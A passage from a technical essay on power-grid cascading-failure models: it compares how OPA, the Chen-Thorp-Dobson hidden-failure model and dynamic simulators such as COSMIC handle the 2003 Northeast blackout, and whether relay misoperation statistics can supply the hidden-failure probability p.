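The power law holds up to around r₀ failures, beyond which the exponential factor dominates. r₀ is 5 when λ is 0.5, 187 when λ is 0.9, and about 20,000 when λ is 0.99. The exponent of −1.5 at the critical point is the same for a very general class of branching processes, regardless of how one failure causes the next.

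Suppose each outage in two grids causes 0.9 further outages on average. In grid A, wrong relay trips cause 0.6 of them and overloads cause 0.3. In grid B, wrong trips cause 0.1 and overloads cause 0.8. If these numbers follow a Poisson distribution, the two grids have the same distribution of cascade sizes. Both utilities then install relays that trip wrongly half as often. The average falls to 0.6 in grid A and 0.85 in grid B, so the power law ends at around 9 failures in A and 80 in B. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the earlier blackout record.

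When several explanations fit the data equally well, the data cannot identify the right one. Statisticians call this an identification problem, and it affects the Chen-Thorp-Dobson model as well as OPA. Both have a heavy tail near a critical loading, and so does CASCADE, although the Chen-Thorp-Dobson model includes wrong relay trips, OPA includes only overloads, and CASCADE has neither relays nor a grid. Dobson and colleagues reasonably treat this agreement as support for the idea of a critical loading, since the idea does not depend on one model's details, but for the same reason the agreement cannot show which details are right.

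A simulation can also closely match the load lost in a single event with the wrong set of line outages. In *Recovering Plausible Transmission Outage Scenarios* (2026), an algorithm searched a test network for sets of line outages that would explain a known pattern of lost load under DC load flow. The true cause was the loss of five lines, which cut off 4.41 units of load. The best match cut off 4.48 units but involved seven lines, only two of them from the true set.

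### City sizes and repair times

The heavy tail of blackout sizes may come from the sizes of cities, which also follow a power law, rather than from cascades. Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020) argue this in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*. In their model, lines trip only on overload, and the grid eventually splits into islands. The island with the largest city is short of power because generators elsewhere had supplied part of its power. In a six-node example where lines normally carry up to 90% of their emergency limit, a cascade cuts off two of the nodes and the city loses 30% of its demand, a loss that would grow in proportion to the city's size.

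According to this theory, the slope of the tail comes from city sizes, and the course of the cascade affects only a constant that multiplies the probability of every large blackout. Nesti and colleagues found similar slopes for American city sizes and for American blackouts measured by customers affected. They also point out that a critical branching process implies an infinite average blackout size, whereas modern estimates from the record's tail imply a finite one. This counts against the simplest branching model, though failed lines and affected customers are different measures of size.

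Under the city explanation, the heavy tail appears only if the network is large enough to contain many cities, perhaps 10,000 nodes, because the cities on a given grid are fixed. Nesti and colleagues did not obtain a power law on a model of the German grid with fewer than 600 nodes. When they gave cities evenly distributed sizes, the heavy tail disappeared. But CASCADE has a heavy tail with identical components, so unequal cities are a possible cause, not a necessary one.

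The later *Scale-free cascading failures* (2024) extends the theory to every simple connected network, but still describes the origin of these blackout sizes as not well understood. Janicka, Sloothaak and colleagues (2026), in *Heavy tails in dynamic flow networks*, prove a version that also covers road traffic and processing networks. In their model, the detailed rules for how overloaded parts fail have little effect on the shape of the tail. They report no consensus on whether the existing general models fully explain the tail.

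Repair times may also contribute to the heavy tails. In *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems*, Hartmann, Deng and colleagues (2023) collected data on failures of individual generators, lines and transformers in Europe and North America. They excluded blackouts but still found heavy tails in the unavailable energy, the lost power multiplied by the length of the outage. Some of the early evidence for heavy-tailed blackouts was also based on energy, so it partly reflects how long restoration took. Neither OPA nor the Chen-Thorp-Dobson model simulates restoration.

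Hartmann and colleagues found signs of more than one mechanism. Outage timing was mostly random, with some traces of the self-organisation that OPA represents. Outage durations fitted highly optimised tolerance better, a theory in which heavy tails result from spreading limited resources, such as repair crews, as efficiently as possible.

These explanations matter because they lead to different advice:

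| Model | How failures spread | What makes the tail heavy | Implication for prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASCADE | Each failure adds load to every component | A critical loading | Keep the loading lower |
| Chen-Thorp-Dobson | Overloads and wrong trips near an outage | A critical loading | Better relays make large blackouts rarer |
| OPA | Overloaded lines go out with probability p1 | A critical loading maintained by growth and upgrades | Preventing small blackouts can make large ones more common |
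| Nesti and colleagues | Overloads split the grid | Unequal city sizes | Grid upgrades make large blackouts only modestly rarer |

Nesti and colleagues therefore suggest spending more on local generation and storage, which would help customers get through a blackout.

### Does slow feedback explain the match?

OPA's developers reply that the details of a cascade have little effect on the long-run statistics because of the slow loop, in which blackouts lead to upgrades. Carreras and colleagues suggest that this feedback "may well be responsible" for OPA's success. Bialek and colleagues, whose working group included Dobson, report the same explanation.

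If a modeller sets p1 too high, the extra blackouts lead to extra upgrades, which make overloads rarer until upgrades again just keep pace with demand. In the long run, an average line therefore needs upgrades just as often whatever the value of p1.

Some evidence supports this. OPA fitted the western record with quite different values of p1 in 2013 and 2019, although other settings had changed too. Blackout records from North America, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China also have broadly similar tails. *Initial review of methods for cascading failure analysis* calls this striking, given how different the power systems are. We would expect such similarity if blackouts prompt upgrades everywhere, but the city explanation would also account for it, since city sizes follow similar distributions in many countries.

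The initial mismatch at 19,402 buses is evidence against the strong form of the claim. The feedback was running in that simulation too, yet the results matched the record only after the researchers reduced p1 on tree-like lines. The earlier experiment on the 118-bus network is also evidence against it, because suppressing small blackouts made large ones more common even after the grid had adjusted. Feedback may determine the average rate of upgrades, but the same number of upgrades can follow many small blackouts or a few large ones.

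The Chen-Thorp-Dobson model has no slow loop but still produces a heavy tail when the user sets the loading near its critical value. The slow loop therefore better explains why a grid might stay near that loading than why the tail is heavy. A more direct test, which Carreras and colleagues do not report, would be to keep the slow loop, replace OPA's overload rule with the Chen-Thorp-Dobson rule, and check whether the statistics change.

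The reply also creates a problem for using OPA to study protection. If the statistics are insensitive to how lines trip, matching them cannot show that the model trips lines correctly. If they are sensitive, the match depends on p1, which the researchers adjusted to obtain it.

### Comparisons between simulators

Researchers can also compare simulators by running them on the same grid. Fitzmaurice (2012) found that steady-state and dynamic models largely agreed, but that a model in which failures simply spread to neighbours gave significantly different results. Agreement depended largely on how each model represented line failures, which are controlled by relays.

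Bialek and colleagues describe a similar comparison for the Italian grid. The outages predicted by a steady-state program called PRACTICE matched those of a detailed dynamic model in the early stages, when slow overloads dominated, but not in the later ones. They also report that engineers trying to reproduce the western blackout of 10 August 1996, which interrupted 30,390 MW of load, had to change their component models substantially before the simulation matched the measurements. They warn that adjusting a program to one blackout may not improve its predictions for others, and that two properly validated programs can produce different sequences from the same fault.

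The working group then ran several widely used steady-state programs on one standard test network, RTS-96. In *Benchmarking Quasi-Steady State Cascading Outage Analysis Methodologies*, Ciapessoni, Cirio and colleagues (2018) compared lost demand, the number of lines lost and the lines each program ranked as critical. They found common trends but also discrepancies, and concluded that an engineer's choice of program can affect the recommendations. A utility deciding which relays to replace first could get different lists from different programs.

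Programs that model relays explicitly perform much like other programs in such comparisons. *Dynamic Modeling of Cascading Failure in Power Systems* (2014) introduced COSMIC, which simulates both the motion of the grid and its protection systems. Its blackout sizes also correlated well with historical trends, so it passed a test similar to OPA's despite using a very different mechanism. *Load Oscillating Attacks of Smart Grids* (2021) later used RTS-96 to compare COSMIC with four other programs and historical data. COSMIC largely followed the general pattern after its users had tuned it, but the programs' results differed more for medium and large blackouts than for small ones. Planners most need simulations of these larger blackouts because there are few real examples.

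Replaying a real event can reveal more than a size distribution, but only if the program has to predict the relay's behaviour. Morgan and colleagues replayed one event in TRELSS, a commercial program that trips predetermined groups of equipment together. A crane had hit a transmission tower in the northwest, and wrong settings on a transformer's relays then disconnected two healthy 240-kilovolt lines. Another line later hit a tree. The area lost 338 MW of load, and TRELSS calculated a loss of 223 MW. But the researchers had entered the transformer and all three lines as initial outages, so the program did not have to predict the relay error. The simulation also used a grid model for heavy summer demand, although the event happened in spring.

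Validation since 2020 has mostly relied on the same kinds of evidence. *Failure Probability Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (2020) reports a simulation that shows two patterns found in the historical record, a heavy tail and an acceleration early in a cascade, but acknowledges that a direct comparison was impossible because the simulated grid and initial faults differed from the real ones. *Benefits and Challenges of Dynamic Modelling of Cascading Failures in Power Systems* (2022) explains that complete blackout data are rare, partly because utilities keep them confidential, so researchers compare statistics instead. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) checks a protection-aware method against detailed simulations of several test systems and finds uneven agreement.

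According to *Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures in Future Renewable European Power Systems* (2026), the main trigger of the Iberian blackout of April 2025 was voltage instability, not line overloads. OPA and the Chen-Thorp-Dobson model are based on overloads and hold voltage constant, so neither could produce such an event. The record of blackout sizes still includes events of this kind, so a modeller who fits p or p1 to that record will use overloads or wrong trips to account for them.

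Data with finer timing could help separate these mechanisms. *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale* uses outages that followed one another within a minute on two transmission systems, and offers the results for calibrating models of protection. Relays can act within a fraction of a second, whereas a hot line may take many minutes to sag into a tree. A model that overstated the role of one of these processes might still match the distribution of blackout sizes but would get the intervals between outages wrong. OPA does not record the time between the steps of a cascade, so its users would have to add timing to the model before they could make this comparison.

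## Could these models have produced the 2003 cascade?

Neither OPA nor the Chen-Thorp-Dobson model could have produced the 2003 cascade by the route it took. Both can simulate the tripping of overloaded lines like those in Ohio. But the lines that tripped next, in Michigan, were not overloaded, and neither model includes the low voltage, power swings or shared relay settings that help explain why they tripped. More detailed simulations can reproduce these steps, but they need far more data and computing time, and they work only if the modeller knows how each relay is set.

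### Has anyone tried?

No published study appears to have run either model on the 2003 blackout. Chen and colleagues worked with models of the western grid, as did Carreras and colleagues, but the blackout happened on the eastern grid. The models' rules can still be compared with the investigators' record of the event.

The closest thing to a direct test is a simulation of the San Diego blackout of September 2011. *Power Grid Vulnerability to Geographically Correlated Failures* (2012) describes a simple model of spreading overloads, run from conditions as close as possible to the real ones. The modellers had to choose how much spare capacity to give the lines, and they tried several values. The simulated cascade developed similarly to the real one but did not follow it exactly. An overload model can therefore come close to a real event, at least when the modeller knows the outcome and can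 compare the results of several settings with it.

Such replays are rare because, as Bialek and colleagues note, utilities seldom release complete data from a cascade.

### What each model includes

| Feature | In 2003 | Chen-Thorp-Dobson model | OPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overload trips | Several Ohio lines were overloaded | Trips every overloaded line | Trips an overloaded line with probability p1 |
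| Low voltage | Helped bring Z inside the relays' zones | None: all voltages are fixed | None: all voltages are fixed |
| Power swings | Tripped lines between Pennsylvania and New York | None | None |
| Shared settings | Many relays had a very long reach | None: wrong trips are independent | None: trips are independent |
| Spread beyond adjacent lines | From Ohio to southwestern Michigan | Only through overloads | Only through overloads |
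| Timing | Minutes between early trips, fractions of a second between later ones | Order of trips only | Rounds of trips only |
| Operators | Shed no load before Sammis–Star tripped | Ideal redispatch after every third trip | Ideal redispatch in every round |

Adding a realistic distance relay to either model would not fix the problem with low voltage. DC load flow ignores reactive power, so current never lags behind voltage and the load angle is always zero. The illustrative Sammis–Star relay, which reaches 100 ohms at 85 degrees, reaches only 100 × cos(85°), or 8.7 ohms, at zero degrees. For Z to fall that low at normal voltage, the line would have to carry

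345² / 8.7 = 13,700 MW

This is more than ten times the line's rating. The real line tripped at only about 9% above its rating.

Neither model includes power swings, because both jump from one steady state to the next. During the blackout, the flow between Ontario and Michigan changed from 3,700 MW westward to 2,100 MW eastward in little more than a second, then turned west again. *Simulating the stochastic dynamics and cascade failure of power networks* (Matthews, Stadie and colleagues, 2018) models the grid continuously under small random disturbances and shows that a line can exceed its limit while the grid moves between two steady states, even if it is within its limit in both.

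The linear equations also cannot show when generators fall out of step. On a real line, power is greatest when the voltages at the two ends are 90 degrees apart, and it decreases beyond that. In DC load flow, it keeps rising in proportion to the angle. The Argenta–Battle Creek line in Michigan reconnected automatically less than a second after it tripped, when the two sides of the open breaker were 70 degrees apart. At that angle, DC load flow overstates the power by 30%. At 120 degrees, it gives more than twice the true figure. Neither model could have reproduced the Michigan reconnection in any case, because neither lets a line reconnect during a cascade.

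The models' treatment of operators is just as unlike the real event. Because OPA redispatches before it tests each round's stressed lines, it would have done something like the load shedding around Cleveland and Akron that could have averted the blackout. The Chen-Thorp-Dobson model waits longer, but its ideal redispatch would still have come by the time the third line tripped. A modeller could turn redispatch off, but would then have to decide when operators do act. Bialek and colleagues call this a substantial challenge, because operators can stop a cascade or let it grow, depending on how well they understand the situation.

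### Which trips would an overload rule catch?

In the simulation by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, two Ohio lines, Galion–Ohio Central–Muskingum and East Lima–Fostoria Central, were overloaded before they tripped. The lines that carried power towards Detroit from the west and north tripped without being overloaded. An overload rule would therefore trip the two Ohio lines but leave the lines towards Detroit in service.

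A simulation that kept the Michigan lines in service would also have been much less likely to trip the Perry–Ashtabula–Erie West line or the connections from New York to its neighbours. The Perry–Ashtabula–Erie West line, northern Ohio's last 345-kilovolt link to the east, was loaded to 130% of its rating after the northern Michigan lines had tripped. The New York connections were well within their normal ratings until Michigan split in two.

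Lowering the line limits until the Michigan lines counted as overloaded would probably also trip other lines that stayed in service that day. Loading does not explain why the Michigan lines tripped when they did, so no single limit is likely to separate them from the lines that did not trip.

The Chen-Thorp-Dobson model has a second way to trip a line, but it would not have spread the cascade to Michigan either. The first major Michigan line to go out was Argenta–Battle Creek, 90 seconds after East Lima–Fostoria Central in Ohio. The two lines do not share a station, so in the model the Ohio outage would not have exposed the Michigan line to a wrong trip. The Michigan line was also not overloaded, so its probability of tripping at that point would have been zero.

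Once Argenta–Battle Creek is out, the model can trip Argenta–Tompkins, because both lines end at Argenta. Battle Creek–Oneida, which tripped half a second later, is harder to reproduce. It shares a station with Argenta–Battle Creek but not with Argenta–Tompkins, so the model would have exposed both remaining lines to a wrong trip at the same time, tripped only one, and then set the other's probability of a wrong trip to zero.

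Either model might still simulate a blackout across much of the region through a different sequence of events, but that would not help a utility find out which relay settings to change.

### Fourteen independent accidents

Counting Sammis–Star, fourteen important lines tripped on zone 3 relays or on zone 2 relays set to act like them. If each trip were an independent hidden failure with p at 0.01, the probability that all fourteen lines would trip is

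0.01¹⁴ = 10⁻²⁸

This is the probability for fourteen particular lines. If 30 lines were exposed and any fourteen of them could trip, there would be about 145 million combinations, but the probability would still be only about 10⁻²⁰.

The calculation is somewhat unfair to the Chen-Thorp-Dobson model, in which the overloaded lines would trip even without hidden failures. But if hidden failures had to account only for the two Argenta lines and the two northern Michigan lines that tripped soon after them, the probability would still be 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million, even if the model exposed all four. The probability is lower still in the version of OPA with a relay term, which gives a line at 90% of its limit a 0.00035 probability of tripping wrongly. Four such trips have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴.

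A shared cause changes the result completely. Suppose there is a 1% chance that utilities across a region have all chosen a reach that is too long for a severe overload, and that each relay then has a 90% chance of tripping when one occurs. The probabilities are:

- **One particular relay trips:** 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009
- **All fourteen trip:** 0.01 × 0.9¹⁴ = 0.0023

Each relay is about as reliable as in the original calculation, but all fourteen are more than 10²⁵ times as likely to trip together. A modeller who knew only the failure rate of individual relays could not tell the two cases apart.

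Matthews and colleagues see a conflict of interest behind cascades like the one in 2003, in which relays cut off much of a network by following their settings. The owner of a line or generator wants it disconnected early, before it is damaged, while the grid operator wants it to stay connected as long as possible.

### The investigators' simulation

The Task Force's engineers did reproduce much of the cascade, using a far more detailed simulation. They first modelled the steady flows and voltages of the whole eastern grid from 15:00 to 16:05:50, just before Sammis–Star tripped. From there, they simulated the grid's motion in quarter-cycle steps, or 240 per second. The simulation included models of relays, generators and their controls, voltage-regulating equipment, automatic load shedding, and how customers' demand responds to changing conditions.

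The results closely matched the recorded flows and voltages for nearly 70,000 steps, until 16:10:40. By then the Michigan lines and the Perry line had tripped and the power surge around Lake Erie had begun. Most of the generators that shut down during the blackout were still running.

The team used the simulation to reconstruct the cascade after the fact. They compared it with the measurements at each moment, and when the two diverged too far, they checked whether a recorder had the wrong time or whether they had overlooked an important event. The close match therefore shows that known physics and equipment can account for the cascade, but not that the same team could have predicted it on the morning of 14 August.

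The reconstruction was still useful because the engineers could change one condition and run it again. They used it to test their explanations of individual events and to see whether different conditions would have changed the outcome. With OPA and the Chen-Thorp-Dobson model, researchers can study similar questions only through averages over many simulated blackouts.

### Dynamic models compared with DC models

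American planning standards require utilities to study cascades caused by overloads, by generators falling out of step, and by voltage instability. Cotilla-Sanchez (2024), in *Modeling Cascading Failures in Power Systems*, notes that a steady-state simulator can handle only the overloads. The other two require at least some dynamic modelling.

In *Dynamic Modeling of Cascading Failure in Power Systems*, Song and colleagues measured how much difference this makes. They compared COSMIC, their dynamic simulator, with a DC simulator on a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 buses. Both programs started from the same 336 pairs of line outages, which earlier work had found to cause large blackouts. For each pair, the team calculated

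R = number of lines that trip in both simulations / number of lines that trip in at least one

If one program trips lines A, B, C and D and the other trips C, D and E, two of the five lines match, so R is 0.4.

| Average over the 336 pairs | COSMIC | DC simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Lines tripped | 7.5 | 26.7 |
| Demand lost | 23,873 MW | 3,040 MW |

R averaged only 0.19, partly because the DC cascades were much longer. They averaged 26.7 line outages to COSMIC's 7.5, so R would have been about 0.28 even if the DC outages had included all of COSMIC's. When Song and colleagues counted just the first ten line outages, the average R rose to 0.35. They concluded that the two kinds of model tend to agree early in a cascade and diverge later, as dynamic effects take over.

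The 2003 cascade had a similar division. A steady-state model could have approximated it reasonably well until 16:10:36, when lines in Michigan began to trip too quickly for the grid to settle between trips. COSMIC can reproduce this kind of acceleration. In one example on a 39-bus network, nothing tripped for 52 seconds after the initial outages, and then six lines tripped within a second.

However, COSMIC's largest blackouts are hard to interpret. When the program cannot solve its equations for part of the grid, it counts that part as completely blacked out. In a separate test with 1,200 random pairs of outages, this happened in about 3% of runs, close to the share that ended in the largest possible blackout. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the program may exaggerate how often very large blackouts occur.

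COSMIC could not have reproduced the 2003 relay trips without changes either. Its distance relays have only a zone 1, while the cascade spread through Ohio and Michigan mainly by zone 3 trips. The version that Cotilla-Sanchez used a decade later still had only a simple zone 1.

### AC models and explicit relays

Some models fall between DC load flow and full dynamic simulation, solving the alternating-current equations for a series of steady states. One, developed in Manchester, includes overloads and hidden failures, along with simplified versions of generator instability and operators' responses. Nedic, Dobson and colleagues used it in *Criticality in a Cascading Failure Blackout Model* to study critical loading, not to replay a particular blackout.

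An AC model would suit the first few minutes of the 2003 cascade. The Task Force concluded that the blackout was not a voltage collapse in the usual sense, because voltages in Ohio were low but stabilised after each trip. An AC model can calculate such voltages, and with the right relay settings it could check whether the measured impedance, Z, had entered zone 3. The East Lima–Fostoria Central line tripped with the voltage at 80% of normal, which at the same power flow reduces Z to 64% (0.8²) of its normal value. But an AC steady-state model needs difficult assumptions about how generators behave and what happens to the grid when the equations have no solution.

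In *A Simulation Testbed for Cascade Analysis*, Hasan, Chhokra and colleagues criticise hidden-failure models for limiting wrong trips to lines that share a bus with the first outage, and for ignoring when events happen. Their model represents breakers and all three zones of a distance relay, with timers for zones 2 and 3. It can simulate a relay that misses a fault or detects one that does not exist, and a breaker that sticks.

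In one experiment on a 14-bus network, a short circuit on one line caused no further outages when the protection worked. When a breaker on that line also stuck closed, several other lines became overloaded and tripped. Another relay defect, introduced 1.5 seconds after the first, overloaded still more lines. This shows how the timing and type of a relay failure can shape a cascade. However, the modellers chose each defect by hand, so the experiment does not show how likely such a combination is.

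Meyur modeled relays explicitly and chose the defective ones at random, as described earlier, then simulated the grid's motion and applied each relay's own logic. The physics and the relay settings determine everything after the initial draw, so Meyur ran each scenario 20 times to sample different sets of defects.

In Meyur's model, the line mentioned earlier that stayed in service at its highest flow tripped in two other disturbances, because voltage at one end had dropped far enough to bring Z inside the relay's zone. The Task Force found the same effect on the real grid in 2003. Some lines in the path of the power surge stayed in service because their voltage was high enough to keep Z outside the zone, not because their current was low.

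Meyur also found that a DC model underestimated the number of outages and missed the collapse of the grid. This is weaker evidence about OPA than it might seem, because Meyur's DC model tripped a line only when the voltages at its ends differed in phase by more than 70 degrees. OPA and the Chen-Thorp-Dobson model use flow limits, which a line would often reach at a much smaller angle.

### What the detail costs

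Even a model with simple physics takes a long time to run on a large grid. Carreras and colleagues needed 50 days of computing to get reliable statistics from OPA on their 19,402-bus model. Song and colleagues say COSMIC is probably too slow for many large statistical studies. So a planner estimating how often large blackouts occur has good reason to use a simpler model and save the detailed one for a few important scenarios.

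Measurements are another limit. Michigan's control system recorded power flows every two seconds, so it missed the fast swings after 16:10:36. The investigators had to use faster recorders elsewhere to follow those swings.

Detailed models also need the actual settings of individual relays, because typical values can give the wrong result. The zone 2 relays at Argenta had an unusually long reach. A modeller who assumed a typical reach might have simulated the voltages and power swings perfectly and still left both lines in service, as OPA would have done.

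## Can misoperation records supply the failure probability?

Misoperation records give a rough idea of how often relays trip wrongly on ordinary days, but they cannot supply the probability that a simulator needs to model a cascade. Utilities count the times a relay trips, but not the times a nearby outage exposed a relay and it correctly did not trip. Most recorded trips also come from everyday events such as lightning, when the rest of the grid is healthy.

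### Where 0.01 came from

Chen and colleagues estimated p from the blackout record in two ways. First, they matched the simulated tail to the real one, as described earlier. They put the slope of the real tail between −1 and −2, which corresponded to a p of roughly 0.01.

This method leaves p very uncertain. On the 179-bus network, the slope was −2.24 with p at 0.005 and −1.85 with p at 0.02, so each doubling of p raised the slope by about 0.2. If that trend continued, any p from about 0.01 to 0.4 would give a slope between −1 and −2. The upper end of that range is far beyond the simulated values, but the blackout record still does little to rule out a large p.

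The second estimate started from the observation that a major disturbance typically involves four or five unlikely hidden failures. If there are five and they are independent, the probability of the whole sequence is about p⁵. The western grid had around 150 such events in the 16 years from 1984 to 1999. To convert this into a probability, Chen and colleagues assumed that a cascade could begin in any cycle of the alternating current, or 60 times a second:

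150 / (16 × 365 × 24 × 60 × 60 × 60) = 5 × 10⁻⁹

The fifth root of this is 0.022, the same order of magnitude as the first estimate. (The paper prints 5.4 × 10⁻⁹, which makes almost no difference to the root.)

The agreement depends on the 60 chances a second. By definition, a hidden failure acts only when another disturbance exposes it, so a cycle in which nothing happens is not a chance at all. It makes more sense to count initiating outages. Suppose the western grid has 5,000 a year. That number is illustrative but realistic, since NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) lists 4,698 protection system operations there in 2024. Over 16 years there would be 80,000 chances, and

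p = (150 / 80,000)^(1/5) = 0.28

The table shows how p changes with the assumed number of chances, while the number of blackouts stays the same.

| Assumed chances for a cascade to begin | Probability per chance | p if an event needs five failures | p if it needs four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 a second | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| One a second | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| One a minute | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.11 | 0.07 |
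| 5,000 a year | 0.002 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

A different correction lowers p. The calculation treats each event as one particular sequence, but an outage usually exposes several lines, any of which might continue the cascade. If each outage exposes four lines, 0.28 is the chance that at least one of them trips wrongly, and p for a single line is about 0.08.

### What the records contain

Owners of transmission lines and generators in North America must now report how their protection performs. NERC defines a misoperation as a failure of a "composite protection system", meaning all the protection for one piece of equipment, to work as intended. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) explains that this includes failing to trip, tripping late, and tripping unnecessarily, with or without a fault. But if one of two duplicate relays is dead and the other clears the fault in time, the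 protection as a whole has worked, so the dead relay is not counted in the statistics and its owner remains unaware of it.

NERC calculates the misoperation rate by dividing misoperations by total protection system operations. The counts in this table come from NERC, except for the last two rows, which come from WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026) and MRO's *2026 Regional Summer Assessment* (2026). MRO is the reliability organisation for the Midwest and central Canada.

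| Area | Period | Operations | Misoperations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 2024 | 19,370 | 1,085 | 5.6% |
| Western grid (WECC) | 2024 | 4,698 | 213 | 4.5% |
| Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic (ReliabilityFirst) | 2024 | 1,843 | 134 | 7.3% |
| Northeast (NPCC) | 2024 | 1,559 | 191 | 12.3% |
| Western grid (WECC) | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,223 | 53 | 4.3% |
| Midwest and central Canada (MRO) | 2025 | 3,127 | 198 | 6.3% |

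Relays have been getting more reliable by this measure. The continental rate was 6.4% in 2020. WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report Summary* (2025) gives a rate of 4.55% for 2024, the lowest in five years. ReliabilityFirst, whose region includes Ohio, counted 277 misoperations in 2016 and 133 in 2024. In Texas, however, the rate rose from 5.2% in 2021 to 6.0% in 2025, according to Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance*.

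Human error causes many misoperations. Incorrect settings accounted for 41% of WECC's misoperations in 2024, and relay failures for 14%. In ReliabilityFirst's region, 39% of misoperations from 2020 to 2024 came from human performance, which covers errors in settings, logic and design as well as mistakes crews left behind after working on a relay. Equipment accounted for 44%, and 17% had an unknown or other cause. ReliabilityFirst considers the unknown cases especially likely to recur, because nobody found the problem. It also says that owners often fail to update a report after they discover the real cause, so these percentages are approximate.

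### A rate per operation is not a probability per exposure

The simulator's p is the fraction of exposed lines that trip wrongly. To calculate it, a utility would have to count the exposed relays that correctly did not trip, which the misoperation rate leaves out. Suppose 1,000 faults each cause one correct trip and expose four other lines. If p is 0.01, there are 40 wrong trips among 1,040 operations, a rate of 3.8%. If each fault exposes ten lines instead, equally reliable relays produce 100 wrong trips among 1,100 operations, or 9.1%.

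The rate also depends on the weather. MRO found that many misoperations happen without a fault, and that their number does not follow the number of correct operations. For example, a region might have 2,000 operations and 100 misoperations in one year, with half of the misoperations happening without a fault. In a calm year with half as many faults, it might have 1,000 operations and 75 misoperations. Its rate would rise from 5% to 7.5% although no relay had become worse.

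A drop in the number of operations contributed to the Northeast's high misoperation rate for 2024. Operations fell from 1,752 to 1,559, which NERC says was probably due to better conditions, tree trimming or new equipment. Misoperations rose from 145 to 191, partly because of flooding and a change in one company's reporting criteria. The rate rose from 8.3% to 12.3%, but it would have been 10.9% if operations had stayed at 1,752. ReliabilityFirst sees the same effect within each year, with higher rates in the first and last quarters, when there are fewer operations.

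Misoperation rates are particularly uncertain for the highest-voltage lines. In ReliabilityFirst's region, the annual rate ranged from 4.4% to 9.7% at 138 kilovolts, and from about 12% to 30% or more at 500 and 765 kilovolts. ReliabilityFirst is not greatly concerned, because these lines have few misoperations in total, but they matter a great deal to a modeller because losing one shifts a large amount of power. If a group of lines had 4 misoperations in 20 operations, the rate would be 20%, but the true long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%.

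Despite these problems, the records can rule out some values of p. With 5,000 initiating outages a year on the western grid and four exposed lines each time, a p of 0.28 implies 5,600 wrong trips a year, a p of 0.08 implies 1,600, and a p of 0.01 implies 200. NERC counted 213 misoperations of all kinds there in 2024. Chen and colleagues chose 0.01, which is about right for ordinary days if four is a reasonable number of exposed lines.

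But independent failures at that rate cannot explain the 150 disturbances. In 2024, the western grid had about 0.047 misoperations for every correct operation. Even if every misoperation were a wrong trip that followed a nearby outage, the probability of five in a row would be 0.047⁵, or about 2 × 10⁻⁷. Over 80,000 initiating outages, this gives 0.02 expected events instead of 150. Relays may have been less reliable before 2000, but doubling the rate still gives fewer than one expected event.

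A single p therefore cannot fit both records if large disturbances consist of independent hidden failures. Either many of those disturbances needed fewer wrong trips because overloads caused the other outages, or wrong trips become much more likely once a grid is in trouble. The simulator includes overloads, so it can still produce large blackouts with p at 0.01. It cannot represent the second possibility, because p is the same during a cascade as in normal operation.

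### Ordinary days and extreme ones

Averages can obscure severe events, as they do in the western grid's figures for the last quarter of 2025. A major outage that quarter caused a loss of generation and customer demand around Wyoming and South Dakota. It included two events with 18 transmission outages each, which WECC says appears to be unprecedented in the last decade. WECC still rated protection performance green, its favourable category, because 53 misoperations in 1,223 operations is a low rate. The outages in those two events each lasted less than 17 minutes, so they could hardly affect a quarterly average.

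Extreme days also expose many relays at once. Texas had 68 sustained transmission outage events on 8 July 2024, when Hurricane Beryl struck, according to Texas RE. Its 138-kilovolt lines had 348 sustained outages in the whole of 2025, and about 23% of those were either consequences of another outage or part of a group with a common cause. These figures are for lines rather than relays, but they show that the lines near a relay often go out of service together.

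Ordinary operation exposes some relay defects much sooner than others. A distance relay with a stuck zone timer will trip wrongly the first time a fault occurs within that zone's reach, whatever the load, and its owner will then find the defect and repair it. A relay whose zone 3 reaches too far may hold correctly through hundreds of lightning strikes, then trip when heavy load coincides with low voltage. Repairs after ordinary faults gradually remove the first kind of defect from the grid but leave the second in place. The remaining defects are therefore increasingly the kind for which past records provide the least information.

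More data of the same kind will not solve this. If relays go through 1,000 independent exposures without a wrong trip, we can be 95% confident that the probability of a wrong trip is below about 0.3% per exposure. But that bound applies only to similar exposures. If none of the 1,000 combined a voltage of 80% with a heavily loaded line, the bound does not cover that state.

NERC has tried to measure the severity of misoperations as well as their frequency. Its misoperation impact score runs from about 0.3 to 1 and depends on the voltage class, the type of equipment, the cause and the category of misoperation, but not on the state of the grid at the time. Two otherwise identical wrong trips would get the same score even if one happened on a mild spring night and the other cut the last path into a city.

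### Would the 2003 trips count?

Most of the zone 3 trips in August 2003 would probably count as misoperations under today's definition, but an owner could argue otherwise. The definition includes unneeded trips without a fault, and owners use zone 3 as backup for faults, not as overload protection. A relay that followed its settings can still have misoperated, since incorrect settings are among the leading causes in the records.

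The case against is that the owners had chosen those settings deliberately, and no loadability rule yet prohibited them. The current rule settles many such cases, but not all, by making an excessive reach a violation. Under the lower of the two ratings in use for the Sammis–Star line, the earlier illustrative relay would have complied with the rule and still tripped, and its owner might report that trip as correct.

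The definition also does not depend on whether an unneeded trip did any good. The trips between Pennsylvania and New York, for example, helped contain the blackout.

The classification would hardly change the statistics in any case. Adding all fourteen zone 2 and zone 3 trips to the continental total for 2024 would raise the misoperation rate from 5.60% to 5.67%. A modeller who estimated p from that rate would get almost the same value whether or not the data included these trips from one of the largest blackouts in North American history.

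### Were relays involved in 70 to 75% of major disturbances?

Hidden-failure research often begins with the claim that relays play a part in most large disturbances. Phadke and Thorp put the share at three quarters in 1996. Chen and colleagues write that more than 70% of major disturbances "involved relaying systems", though not necessarily as the initiating event. Both figures rest on the industry's reviews of disturbances, and newer data show a somewhat smaller share. In 2023, misoperations occurred in 46 of the 70 transmission-related events that met NERC's criteria for analysis (66%), and in 2024 they occurred in 34 of 60 (57%).

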